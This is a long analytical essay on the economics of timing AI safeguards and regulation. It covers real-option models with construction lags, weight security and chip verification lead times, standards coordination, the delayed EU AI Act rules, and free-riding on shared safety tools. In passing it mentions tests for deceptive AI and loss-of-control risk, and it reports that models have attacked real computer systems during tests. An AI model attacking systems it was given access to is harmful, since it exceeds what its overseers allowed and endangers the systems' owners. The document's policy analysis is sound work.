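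### How lead time changes the value of waiting

Majd and Pindyck's *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (working paper 1985, journal version 1987) added construction time to the standard option model. In their example, a factory costs $6 million and the firm can spend at most $1 million a year, so building takes at least six years. The factory earns nothing until it is finished. Its value has a volatility of 20 per cent, and each year without it costs the firm 6 per cent of that value. If the firm could build overnight, it should wait until a finished factory was worth $8.6 million. With six years of construction, the threshold rises to $11 million, about double the present value of the outlays. At 40 per cent volatility, that threshold is $24.5 million.

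The rise from $8.6 million to $11 million comes from the six years of earnings that the firm loses during construction. Without those earnings, the $11 million factory is worth $7.7 million to a firm starting today, or 1.36 times the present value of the outlays. A firm that could build overnight needs 1.43 times, so the long lead time does not make the firm more cautious about uncertainty itself. Unlike a factory, a safeguard against a future danger loses nothing during construction as long as it is ready in time.

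Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in 1996 that construction lags can weaken or reverse the usual tendency of uncertainty to delay investment. *Finite project life and uncertainty effects on investment* (Gryglewicz, Huisman and Kort, 2008) attributes this result to the firm's ability to abandon an unfinished project in bad times. This limits what the firm can lose by starting, while a firm that has not started when a boom arrives will miss its first years.

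Pindyck's widget factory illustrates this. Suppose the factory now takes a year to build, and the firm pays $50 to start and $750 on completion. By the second payment, the firm knows whether the price has risen to $150 or fallen to $50, and it abandons the project if the price has fallen. Starting now is worth $359 and waiting a year is worth $349, whereas without the lead time waiting was better by $86. If the price could instead rise to $200 or fall to zero, the advantage of starting now would grow from $10 to $33, so greater uncertainty becomes a reason to start. This result depends on the firm being able to abandon the project. If it had to pay the $750 whatever happened, starting now would be worth only $268 in the original case, and the firm should wait.

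*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) studies an electricity company that pays a penalty whenever demand exceeds its capacity. Because of that penalty, the company resembles a safety agency more closely than a widget maker does. When plants take one year to build, more uncertainty makes the company delay investment. When they take eight years, uncertainty matters much less, and for plausible parameter values the company invests slightly earlier and builds smaller plants. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) also finds that uncertainty discourages investment when the construction lag is short. When the lag is long enough, some uncertainty encourages investment and a great deal discourages it.

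*The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* (Delaney, 2022) finds that a construction lag can also be a reason to wait. If the payoff is growing, a lag by itself makes investors start sooner. But if the odds are unclear enough, the lag makes an investor who plans for the worst case wait, because in that case the payoff grows slowly or shrinks during construction. For a safeguard, however, the worst case is usually that the danger arrives early, and someone who plans for that will start sooner.

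### A safeguard that takes three years

Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build. The danger it guards against has a 35 per cent chance of arriving within three years and a 50 per cent chance of arriving within four. Waiting a year to start building therefore raises the chance that the safeguard will be late from 35 to 50 per cent.

A builder who waits gets a better design. If the safeguard costs $100 million today and a year's progress cuts the price by a fifth, waiting a year saves $20 million. If waiting also carries a 15% chance of being late, then, ignoring interest, it is worthwhile only if being late would cost less than $133 million ($20 million divided by 0.15). The theft of a frontier model could easily cost more, so a lower price is seldom a good enough reason to wait.

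A more effective design is a better reason to wait. The safeguard will be on time in 65 per cent of cases if the builder starts now and in 50 per cent if the builder waits. To be equally good, the later design must therefore prevent 1.3 times as much harm when it is on time. A year could plausibly bring that much improvement in software for detecting a model's errors, but is unlikely to in locked rooms and background checks.

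The 15 points also don't measure how late the safeguard will be. Waiting leaves people unprotected for a full extra year if the danger has arrived by the end of year three, and for about six months on average if it arrives during year four. The probability-weighted average is about five extra months without protection. This average is the better measure when harm builds up over time, as with fraud, while the 15 points are better when a single early failure does most of the damage.

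A warning helps builders only if it leaves them enough time to build. If building takes three years and news arrives a year from now that the danger is two years away, a builder who has not started by then will finish a year late. It can therefore be worth paying just to shorten the lead time. A builder who cut it to two years could wait a year, use the better design and still finish by the end of year three, when the danger arrives.

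Faster AI progress would bring these dates forward. If the danger approached twice as fast, the 50 per cent chance would come at the end of year two, before even a safeguard started today would be ready.

### Security, testing and chips

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, described five levels of security for them. It judged that developers could not yet reach the highest level, meant to stop the most capable states, and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Some measures are quick, such as keeping fewer copies and giving fewer employees access, but others take longer because they need new hardware or buildings. Security added after a theft cannot recover the copied weights, so it has to be in place before the model is ready.

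The legal researchers Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to issue voluntary security standards for the whole AI supply chain now, build the capacity to test models before release, and obtain the power to gather information from developers. They present this as preparing to regulate without yet deciding what the rules should be. Their case partly assumes that institutions take a long time to build, but they give no figures for this. They also expect taxpayers to pay nearly all of the cost. That seems right for public testing staff, but strong security is expensive for any company that follows the standard.

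Britain's experience supports their assumption about lead times. The government announced an AI taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which published its first test results in May 2024. Its first joint pre-release test with its American counterpart, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed that November. This took 19 months, with generous funding and strong political support. Even Anthropic, which already had the staff and the models, took seven and a half months to automate its search for jailbreaks.

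Hiring adds to the delay, because someone who tests whether a model could help to make a biological weapon must understand both biology and language models, and may need a security clearance. Most of what evaluators learn about designing a fair test remains useful when the model changes, so training them early is a safer investment than perfecting a particular test.

Building verification features into AI chips can take even longer. These features would verify a chip's location or the kind of computation it is running, which could help governments enforce export controls or an agreement to limit training. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have given the government 180 days after enactment to require location checks on exported AI chips. That deadline is feasible only where existing hardware can support the checks. In December 2025 it emerged that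 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had built location software that would run first on its Blackwell chips, using security functions they already had. A feature that needs new circuits requires a new chip design, which takes years.

The new chips then have to displace those already in use. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and nobody retires old chips, then two years after the feature becomes standard, chips without it will supply only 16 per cent of the total. Faster growth would shrink that share sooner. But the old chips will still do as much work as before, and 16 per cent of the world's computing power may be plenty for someone who wants to avoid inspection.

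### When everyone would rather someone else switched first

A standard is also useful only if companies adopt it. If a standards body sets a bad standard early, companies build their products and records around it, and changing it later is expensive. If no standard is ready in time, each developer tests in its own way, and customers and regulators cannot compare the results.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner explained in 1985 why users may keep an old standard they would all like to leave. Each gains from the new standard only if others switch too. If everyone knows that everyone prefers the new one, they all switch. But if they are unsure of one another's preferences, each may wait for someone else to switch first. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia.

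Two laboratories that share an old format for reporting incidents may both keep it even when both would gain from switching to a new one. Suppose each knows what it would gain if both switched, but not what the other would gain. Each gain is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and a laboratory that switches alone loses 0.5. A laboratory will follow the other if its own gain is positive, but it will go first only if its gain is above 0.71, because with a smaller gain it does better to wait and see whether the other switches. As a result, neither switches in half of the cases where both would gain.

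In this example, the share of chances missed this way equals the loss from moving alone. Software that translates between the two formats might reduce that loss from 0.5 to 0.1, so that only a tenth of the chances would be missed. Talking also helps when both laboratories favour the change. But Farrell and Saloner found that it can make inertia worse when the laboratories' interests differ, because one that would have followed reluctantly can announce its opposition and discourage the other from starting.

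A 1986 paper examined what happens when a standard already has many users and new users arrive over time. The first people to choose a better alternative have few others to connect with, so it may never catch on. But newcomers can also rush to a new standard without considering the users they leave stranded on the old one. Announcing a product before it is ready can change the outcome by persuading people to hold off from adopting the old standard. Similarly, the promise of a better AI safety test next year may be enough to stop companies from adopting a usable one today.

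### How Europe's standards came late

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its most detailed duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing. It states its requirements in general terms and relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its method is good enough.

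The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to write these standards by April 2025. That would have given companies 16 months before most high-risk duties began in August 2026. The work fell well behind because it required agreement among experts from many countries, and because existing international standards were a poor basis, since they dealt mainly with an organisation's own risks and not with harm to people's rights. In October 2025 the two bodies shortened their procedures, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. On that timetable the work would take about 43 months instead of 23, and the standards would appear four months after companies had to comply.

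In July 2025, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law, citing missing standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would begin once the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on a final date if they were not ready by then. The European Parliament adopted the AI part of the package in June 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the resulting regulation postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI built into products such as machinery has until August 2028.

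Some other duties began on time. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, notes that banks welcomed the delay to the high-risk rules but still had to tell customers about their use of chatbots from that month. A bank can do this without a long technical standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, describes the law as partly applicable, with full effect due in 2028.

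Critics disagree about what was wrong with the delay. Civil-society groups objected that people would go longer without protection from systems that affect their jobs or credit. Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes to it are "more cosmetic than real", so Brussels has only bought time. Mills's account supports her on one point, since the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight are unchanged for all eight categories of stand-alone system.

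Some postponement made sense given the state of the standards in 2026. The earlier mistake was basing the compliance date on an optimistic forecast of the lead time, with little room for error. But the postponement meant that companies that had prepared for August 2026 paid for compliance more than a year early, while those that held back saved money. Companies may now expect the next date to move too, and prepare less.

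If the rules had taken effect only once the standards were finished, companies would not have had to guess how to comply. But many of the experts who write the standards work for companies that must follow them, and they would have had a reason to work slowly. A fixed date avoids that problem, but only if people believe it will hold. The Commission could also prepare a simpler fallback in advance, since the Act lets it issue its own common specifications when harmonised standards are late.

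For general-purpose models, the EU relied on a code of practice instead. The Commission published it in July 2025, about ten months after drafting began. The code also missed its deadline, by about two months, but a voluntary code does not need the formal votes that a European standard does, and the Commission can revise it more easily.

### Which parts can be settled early?

If the parts of a standard can be settled at different times, there is less need to choose between a bad early standard and a good late one. A part is worth settling early if many organisations have to do it the same way and it will still make sense when models change. Parts that depend on what current models can do should stay open.

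| Safeguard | Settle early | Keep open to revision |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Who reports, to whom and how soon; the model version, the events and the harm | Categories of incident and levels of severity |
| Logging | File format, storage time and who may read the logs | Which patterns set off an alarm |
| Outside testing | Secure access for testers, confidentiality and legal protection | The tests and their pass marks |
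| Security of weights | Records of copies and access, secure buildings | Defences against particular methods of attack |
| AI chips | A secure identity for each chip and protected software updates | What the software checks and reports |

Reports and logs are the most urgent, since nobody can fill gaps in them later. A common format also lets researchers compare this year's failures with those of 2028. Test thresholds go out of date much faster. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually excludes more of the models it was meant to cover. The Act allows the Commission to change the figure without a new law. Winter and Bullock recommend more generally that regulators be able to update definitions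 faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

Revising thresholds also makes it harder for companies to plan, and each review gives them another chance to lobby for a weaker threshold. Publishing a timetable for revisions and keeping the old threshold in force until a new one replaces it would limit both problems. If the old threshold expired first, anyone who could delay its replacement would have a reason to do so.

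The same division can spare the builder of the three-year safeguard from having to choose between starting and waiting. If the first year is spent finding a site, hiring staff and arranging secure access to models, which any design would need, the builder can start now and choose the design a year later, when more is known. The safeguard is still ready at the end of year three, and the builder gets the better design without the extra 15 points of risk. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, the builder can stop and lose only the first year's spending. *A model of sequential investment* (Bar-Ilan and Strange, 1998) reaches a similar conclusion about firms. A firm should begin the first stage on weaker evidence than it would require for the second if stages take long enough, prices are uncertain enough and it can suspend work between stages.

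Even parts of a standard that look permanent can turn out wrong. A log format designed for chatbots may record every message but miss the files that an AI agent deleted or the payments it made. An early format should therefore include a version number and room for new kinds of events, so that laboratories can extend it without all having to replace it at once.

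## Should regulators wait until they know more?

A legislature that delays an AI law keeps its options open, much as an investor does by delaying an investment. Rinehart (2025) made this comparison in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Commentators often worry about the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to move faster than law. Rinehart thinks the best response to a widening gap is often to wait, because lawmakers can then see where problems arise before they choose a remedy. On this view, lawmakers should pass a law only if its benefits exceed its costs by enough to make up for the flexibility they lose.

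Existing law already covers AI while legislators wait. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI. He also points to court rulings on discrimination and to the government's powers to protect consumers and recall products. He admits that companies face uncertainty when legislators keep their options open, which helps explain why large technology firms ask for federal legislation. But he thinks badly conceived state laws, passed in a hurry to give companies certainty, could leave everyone worse off.

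### What if the first law is wrong?

Uncertainty is a reason to wait only if a bad law is hard to replace. Winter and Bullock argue this point, but Rinehart does not. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, changing the $100 million threshold would have taken another bill. Congress is even slower, and only 27 of its bills became law in 2023.

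Suppose that one of two harms will turn out to be serious, and lawmakers cannot yet tell which. A rule against either costs companies 30 a year and prevents 100 of damage a year if it targets the serious one. Passing a rule on a guess therefore gains 20 a year on average, and lawmakers give up that 20 if they wait a year to learn which harm is serious. But if they guess now and are wrong, society is 100 worse off than under the right rule for each further year the wrong one stays in place. They will be wrong half the time, so waiting is better unless they can replace a mistaken rule within about five months of discovering the mistake, which few legislatures can do. If they learn nothing during the year, however, they have lost the 20 and face the same choice as before.

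A law against regulating can be just as hard to undo. In 2025 Congress considered stopping the states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by a vote of 99 to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed it partly because it would have closed off choices, since Congress would have been unlikely to reverse the ban or to pass a substantial federal law in place of the state ones.

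### Preparing to regulate before deciding how

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but start preparing for it immediately, a strategy they call radical optionality. A preview of their essay listed five assumptions. AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within about ten years. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it. Governments will eventually have to govern it to some degree because of its military uses. Building the institutions to do so takes so long that a government that waits for certainty may start too late. The full essay leaves out the assumption about benefits. The argument holds without it, since somebody who expects AI to do more harm than good has at least as much reason to want a competent regulator.

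Besides the security standards and model testing described earlier, the essay recommends several ways to get information to governments. Developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive facts privately, and auditors would check both. The reporting burden can be small; a rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. Employees who report a serious danger would have legal protection even if their company had broken no law. Governments would share what they learn with one another and with their allies.

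Other recommendations are that governments pay more for technical staff and that Congress override state laws only after deciding on a federal approach. Governments could also keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies and write some rules to take effect only if a specified event occurs.

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on all this, because even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the money. That goes too far, since the same reasoning would justify nearly any expense and doesn't help governments choose between policies that compete for the same few experts. They are more careful in answering people who fear that a regulator with new powers will look for excuses to use them. They rely on oversight by elected officials and deliberately leave out any expansion of emergency powers, which a government could turn against its critics.

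Two readers who replied to a shorter article by Bullock (2026) raised further difficulties. One doubted that American agencies could build expertise after the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission is no longer politically independent. The other thought the harder problem was deciding when to use the new capacity. Adner and Levinthal's objection to managers' "options" applies here too, because a government can prepare indefinitely without anyone having to decide whether to act. Conditional rules would help because they specify in advance when to act.

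### Learning that comes with time

Regulators also need to know how fast people should adopt AI while the evidence is still coming in. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch, sector by sector, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, which means it turns out to have many harmful uses. If so, the disaster is equally likely to strike in any year, no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology. Some of the sectors using it when the disaster strikes will be unable to switch back.

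In their example, the chance that a disaster lies ahead starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. A given year has about a 95 per cent chance of passing without a disaster if one lies ahead, and is certain to if none does. One year without a disaster therefore lowers the 20 per cent to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.80), or about 19.2 per cent.

A sector should adopt a new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. The sectors where harm would be smallest therefore adopt first. The table applies the paper's formula to the paper's own example, in which the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back.

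| Years without a disaster | Chance that one lies ahead | Sectors that should have adopted if the new technology improves 2.6% a year | Sectors that should have adopted if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.2% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | All | 58% |

After the first two decades or so, faster progress calls for slower adoption. Harm grows with the technology's capability, so a disaster is worse when progress is fast. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, which makes a few years' delay matter less. Sectors where the harm would be smaller than the output should instead adopt sooner when progress is faster.

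In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. They show that a government can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

The decades in the table come from illustrative numbers, so they don't show how long AI adoption should take. A more serious weakness is that the model gives every quiet year the same weight, whatever the technology could do at the time. Ten years of harmless chatbots would make the model's planner more confident about agents that run a power grid. When AI systems change every few months, much of the reassurance from a quiet year applies only to systems no longer in use.

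### Learning that comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, asks the same question but assumes that regulators discover a harm only if people use the technology. The more widely people use it, the more likely regulators are to discover the harm.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and has a 30 per cent chance of also causing damage of 4 in each. Adopting it for one period loses 0.2 on average, so a regulator who could learn nothing would refuse. But adopting it everywhere in the first period reveals whether it is harmful. If adoption is reversible, the regulator can stop if AI proves harmful. In the other 70 per cent of cases, society gains another 1, worth 0.9 after discounting. The expected total is −0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.43, while refusing is worth nothing. With these numbers, a regulator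 should allow adoption as long as the chance of harm is below 39 per cent, compared with 25 per cent without learning.

If adoption is irreversible, the information comes too late to use, and society loses 0.2 on average in each period, or 0.38 in total after discounting. A smaller rollout can still be worthwhile if harm is slightly less likely. At a 26 per cent chance of harm, adopting everywhere loses about 0.08, but adopting in just under half the economy gains 0.12, because the regulator can expand adoption if nothing goes wrong. At 30 per cent, no irreversible rollout of any size is worthwhile.

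Gans uses the term "lab learning" for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that evidence arrives without anyone adopting AI. If laboratory tests would catch half of all harms, waiting one period for the results is worth 0.225 in the example, which is more than irreversible adoption but less than reversible adoption. The tests would have to catch about three-quarters of harms for waiting to be the best choice. The two papers therefore reach different conclusions about adoption mainly because they make different assumptions about where evidence comes from. Regulators can investigate where it comes from separately for each kind of harm.

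Laboratory evidence is reliable when a product works the same way in the test as it does afterwards, as with Gans's examples such as drugs, medical treatments and building codes. It is much less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A test can show that a chatbot writes passable school essays, but not whether pupils will stop trying or will learn more by using it as a personal tutor. Acemoglu and Lensman also mention schools, where they suggest AI may be impossible to remove once it has spread. If both papers are right, schools are an especially difficult case, because regulators can learn about the harm only through use that they may be unable to reverse. The sensible course is to try AI in a limited number of schools and leave others out for comparison.

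### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Real regulators learn in both ways at once, and developers usually know more than regulators do. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models all of this together. In each period, a developer chooses how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. Some side effects may appear only after the technology has spent enough time at a given scale. The developer also cares less about harm than society does, or gains more from success.

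In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator caps the technology's scale in each period and revises the cap as public evidence comes in. The cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself with only that evidence. Below the cap, the developer pays no tax and can go as slowly as it likes. They prove that no other policy gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the developer privately learns and however little it cares about the harm.

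To see why, suppose that one step in scaling up would bring society a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 3 if it is harmful, and that public evidence puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent. The step is worth 0.2 on average, so the cap allows it. The developer would receive the whole gain but bear only 1 of the 3 in losses. Now suppose the developer's private tests have a one-in-three chance of raising the estimated chance of harm to 60 per cent, and otherwise show that the technology is safe. After a bad result the step is worth −0.2 to the developer, so it stops. Society gets 0 in those cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 0.67 instead of 0.2. Because the developer bears less of the loss, it is keener than society to go ahead, so whenever it chooses to stop, society should want it to stop too.

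The speed limit is also the only one of the policies with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway. That is attractive after the EU postponed its high-risk rules, but the model doesn't include lobbying or changes in the regulator's aims.

The guarantee holds whatever the developer privately knows, but to choose the cap, the regulator still has to know how public evidence will arrive, including how much will come from the passage of time and how much from use. So the theorem does not settle the disagreement between Gans and the team of Acemoglu and Lensman. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them, all of which a pacing proposal has to specify.

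### Does waiting produce information?

Regulators learn little about most harms just by waiting. They learn when somebody runs a test, compares users with non-users or reports an incident. For five possible harms from AI, the table separates what regulators can learn from time, from testing and from use.

| Harm | What reveals it | Does waiting alone teach regulators much? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty medical software | Tests before release | No, unless someone uses the time for testing |
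| Weaker learning in schools | Several years of use | No, unless some schools use AI |
| AI-aided cyberattacks | Attacks, including on people who do not use AI | Yes, if victims report them |
| Help in making a biological weapon | Tests before release, or an attack | No |
| Loss of human control | Tests and near misses, or the loss itself | No |

The case for waiting is strongest when harms build up gradually, because regulators can see early damage while most of the harm is still avoidable. But they can only see it if someone measures it. A government that didn't track junior hiring before AI agents spread will find it hard to say later what the agents changed.

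When a catastrophe can happen only once and cannot be reversed, it may itself be the first clear evidence of the danger. Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence of safety. Suppose it seems equally likely that a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year or no chance at all. Ten years without one would lower the probability that the danger is real only from 50 to 47.5 per cent. If the danger would also cause a visible near miss in half of all years, five years without a near miss would lower that probability from 50 to about 3 per cent. Regulators can therefore learn much more from whether near misses occur than from the absence of a catastrophe, but only if companies have to report them.

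Rinehart writes that for existential risks, detection is more important than prevention. This is right if detection means looking for warning signs, and it then supports much of what Winter and Bullock propose, but it makes no sense as a reason to wait for the event. Kolt (2024) argues that ordinary regulation tends to overlook rare catastrophes of this sort, and sets out principles for preparing rules against them. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that, by default, regulators of new technologies update their rules as they learn, but lists extreme risks among the features that can call for special treatment.

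In 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to pause training for six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, in hindsight, the letter was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. What people learned is strong evidence for Gans's view, since nobody could have studied those systems without building them. The lack of significant harm is weaker evidence, because three years without a catastrophe would have been likely even if the danger was real, and models have meanwhile attacked real computer systems during tests.

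Developers keep releasing AI systems and customers keep adopting them while a regulator waits. In McDonald and Siegel's example of the Everglades canal, the park stays as it is until the government decides to build. But AI spreads without a law, and some of that spread is hard to reverse. Suppose half of the sectors that adopt a system cannot later give it up, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. If adoption rises from 20 to 60 per cent while regulators wait, the share of the economy that could not comply with a later ban grows from 10 to 30 per cent. Waiting keeps a regulator's choices open only if a mistaken law would be harder to undo than the adoption that happens without one.

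A regulator who waits also lets developers decide how much evidence to produce and who bears the risk. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a system now or spend another period testing it. Competition can push both to release when they would jointly gain by testing first. It can also lead a firm to hold back and learn from its rival's release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that the regulator first decide whether a system may go straight to the public or must go through a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw it. A trial makes the developer wait too, and it produces evidence before the public bears the risk.

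## Why might everyone wait for someone else to pay for safety?

Once researchers publish a test for deceptive AI, any laboratory can run it without limiting another's use. Economists call such things public goods, and they include most published safety research and many shared tools. Rival companies, regulators and the public all benefit, whether or not they helped to pay.

Companies that contributed nothing to METR's evaluations can still read the results and copy the methods. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which gave it free access to their models.

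Some knowledge spreads less freely. When METR assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Published tests can also become less useful, because later models may train on the answers. But where a safety tool does spread, each laboratory has reason to put off paying for it, because the tool will be cheaper next year and another laboratory may have paid for it by then. Laboratories are therefore waiting for one another as well as for better technology, unlike the generations in Kennedy's incentive trap, which each leave the voyage to the next.

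### How much longer does a lone payer wait?

Suppose that N laboratories would each gain v from a shared safety tool, and that its cost, c, falls at the rate g. With a discount rate of r, a single buyer should wait until the cost reaches rv/(r + g). The whole group gains Nv, so it should pay when

c = N·rv/(r + g).

A laboratory paying alone counts only its own gain and waits for a cost N times lower. The extra delay is therefore

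ln(N)/g.

With five laboratories and costs falling at a continuous 50 per cent a year, this comes to about 3.2 years.

If each laboratory would gain $6 million and the discount rate is 10 per cent, the five should buy the tool together when it costs $5 million. A laboratory paying alone would wait until it costs $1 million. Buying at the earlier date would gain the group $25 million, and the delay reduces this to about $21 million. The loss is fairly modest because the tool becomes much cheaper in the meantime. But the public also gains. If its gain is nine times that of the five laboratories together, the total benefit is 50 times one laboratory's, and the delay grows to 7.8 years.

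This is only an illustration. It assumes that the laboratories benefit equally, that they cannot share the cost of the tool, that this cost falls regardless of what they do, and that the tool still costs more today than the group should pay. It also treats the benefit as constant, although the need for a safety tool may grow suddenly. Unequal benefits shorten the delay. A laboratory that receives half of the total benefit waits only 1.4 years longer than the group should.

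Faster progress also shortens the delay, from 3.2 years to 1.6 if costs fall at 100 per cent a year. But the cost still has to fall fivefold before anyone pays. If the progress that makes the tool cheaper also makes models more dangerous, the danger will have grown by the same amount by then, in less time.

### Hoping that somebody else will pay

The formula assumes that the lone payer expects no help. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, studied cases where each person hopes that another will act. In their example, the whole village is safe once any one villager slays the dragon. Each villager knows how hard the job would be for himself but not for his neighbours, so each waits a while in case someone who would find it easier acts first.

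In a simplified version, two laboratories would each gain 3 from a safety tool with a known, fixed cost of 2. A laboratory that pays now is left with 1, while one that lets the other pay is left with 3. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a laboratory loses 0.1 by waiting a year. Waiting is still worthwhile if the other has more than a 5 per cent chance of paying during that year, because a 5 per cent chance of saving 2 is also worth 0.1.

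The two laboratories are in balance when each has a 5 per cent chance of paying in any year. If each thought the other's chance was higher than that, both would wait, and if each thought it was lower, both would pay at once. At 5 per cent each, the chance that somebody pays is about 10 per cent a year and the expected delay is 10 years, although either could gain by paying today. The result would be different if they could settle who pays, because a laboratory that knew for certain that the other never would should pay immediately.

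More laboratories make the wait longer. Each still needs a 5 per cent yearly chance that someone else will pay, but that chance is now spread across several others. With five laboratories, each has only a 1.25 per cent chance of paying each year, and the expected delay is 16 years. As the number of laboratories grows, the expected delay approaches 20 years.

That result depends on everyone having the same cost. In Bliss and Nalebuff's model, the person with the lowest cost acts first, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with a low cost. If costs in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 3, and each laboratory knows only its own, the expected delay is five years with two laboratories and two years with five. Frontier laboratories hire similar people and buy similar chips, so the assumption of equal costs probably fits them better. A university or a small non-profit may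 have the lowest cost for work that needs little computing power, and so act first.

Falling costs shorten this contest because a laboratory saves less and less by holding out. In the example with the $6 million benefit, nobody pays until the cost reaches $1 million. The five laboratories then wait for one another for an average of 1.7 more years. The total delay is nearly five years, compared with 16 years at a constant cost.

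### Waiting to learn from others

Laboratories may also be unsure whether a safety method works, and prefer to let someone else pay to find out. The economists Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale analysed this kind of delay in 1994. In their model, firms learn how promising an investment is by seeing how many others make it. If every firm with an opportunity were about to invest, each would hold back briefly to learn from the others. But waiting teaches them nothing if no one invests, so just enough firms invest to make waiting no better than investing. The firms learn slowly, and beyond a certain number, adding more firms does not speed up the learning. Sometimes investment stops altogether even though it would have been profitable.

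The same logic applies when laboratories learn from one another's results. Suppose a new monitoring method costs 1 to try, has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 2 and is otherwise worthless, and one trial shows every laboratory whether it works. A laboratory that tries it first gains 0.2 on average. One that sees a rival's result first can copy a success and skip a failure, so it gains 0.6 on average. If gains a year away are worth nine-tenths as much, waiting is better when the chance that some rival will try the method exceeds about 6 per cent a year. If all laboratories are equally likely to try it, and each is indifferent between trying and waiting, the chance that anyone tries it in a given year is 11 per cent with two laboratories and only 7 per cent with five.

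Secrecy removes one reason to wait, because a laboratory can't benefit from results that a rival will never publish. But the laboratory may then repeat an experiment that has already failed elsewhere, and nobody outside the two laboratories learns anything.

### What companies, donors and governments spend

Anthropic has published one of the few direct figures for safety investment, an estimate that safety took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. Research driven by AI took about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cautions that the 6 per cent relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

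Spending on safety research may still be large. Gan also draws on the accounts that Anthropic filed before its share sale. Computing and infrastructure cost the company $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. In the first half of the year, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. If 73 per cent went to research and the July week was typical, safety research used about $240 million of computing power in a quarter. The real figure is probably lower, because some of that 73 per cent went to serving free users of Claude.

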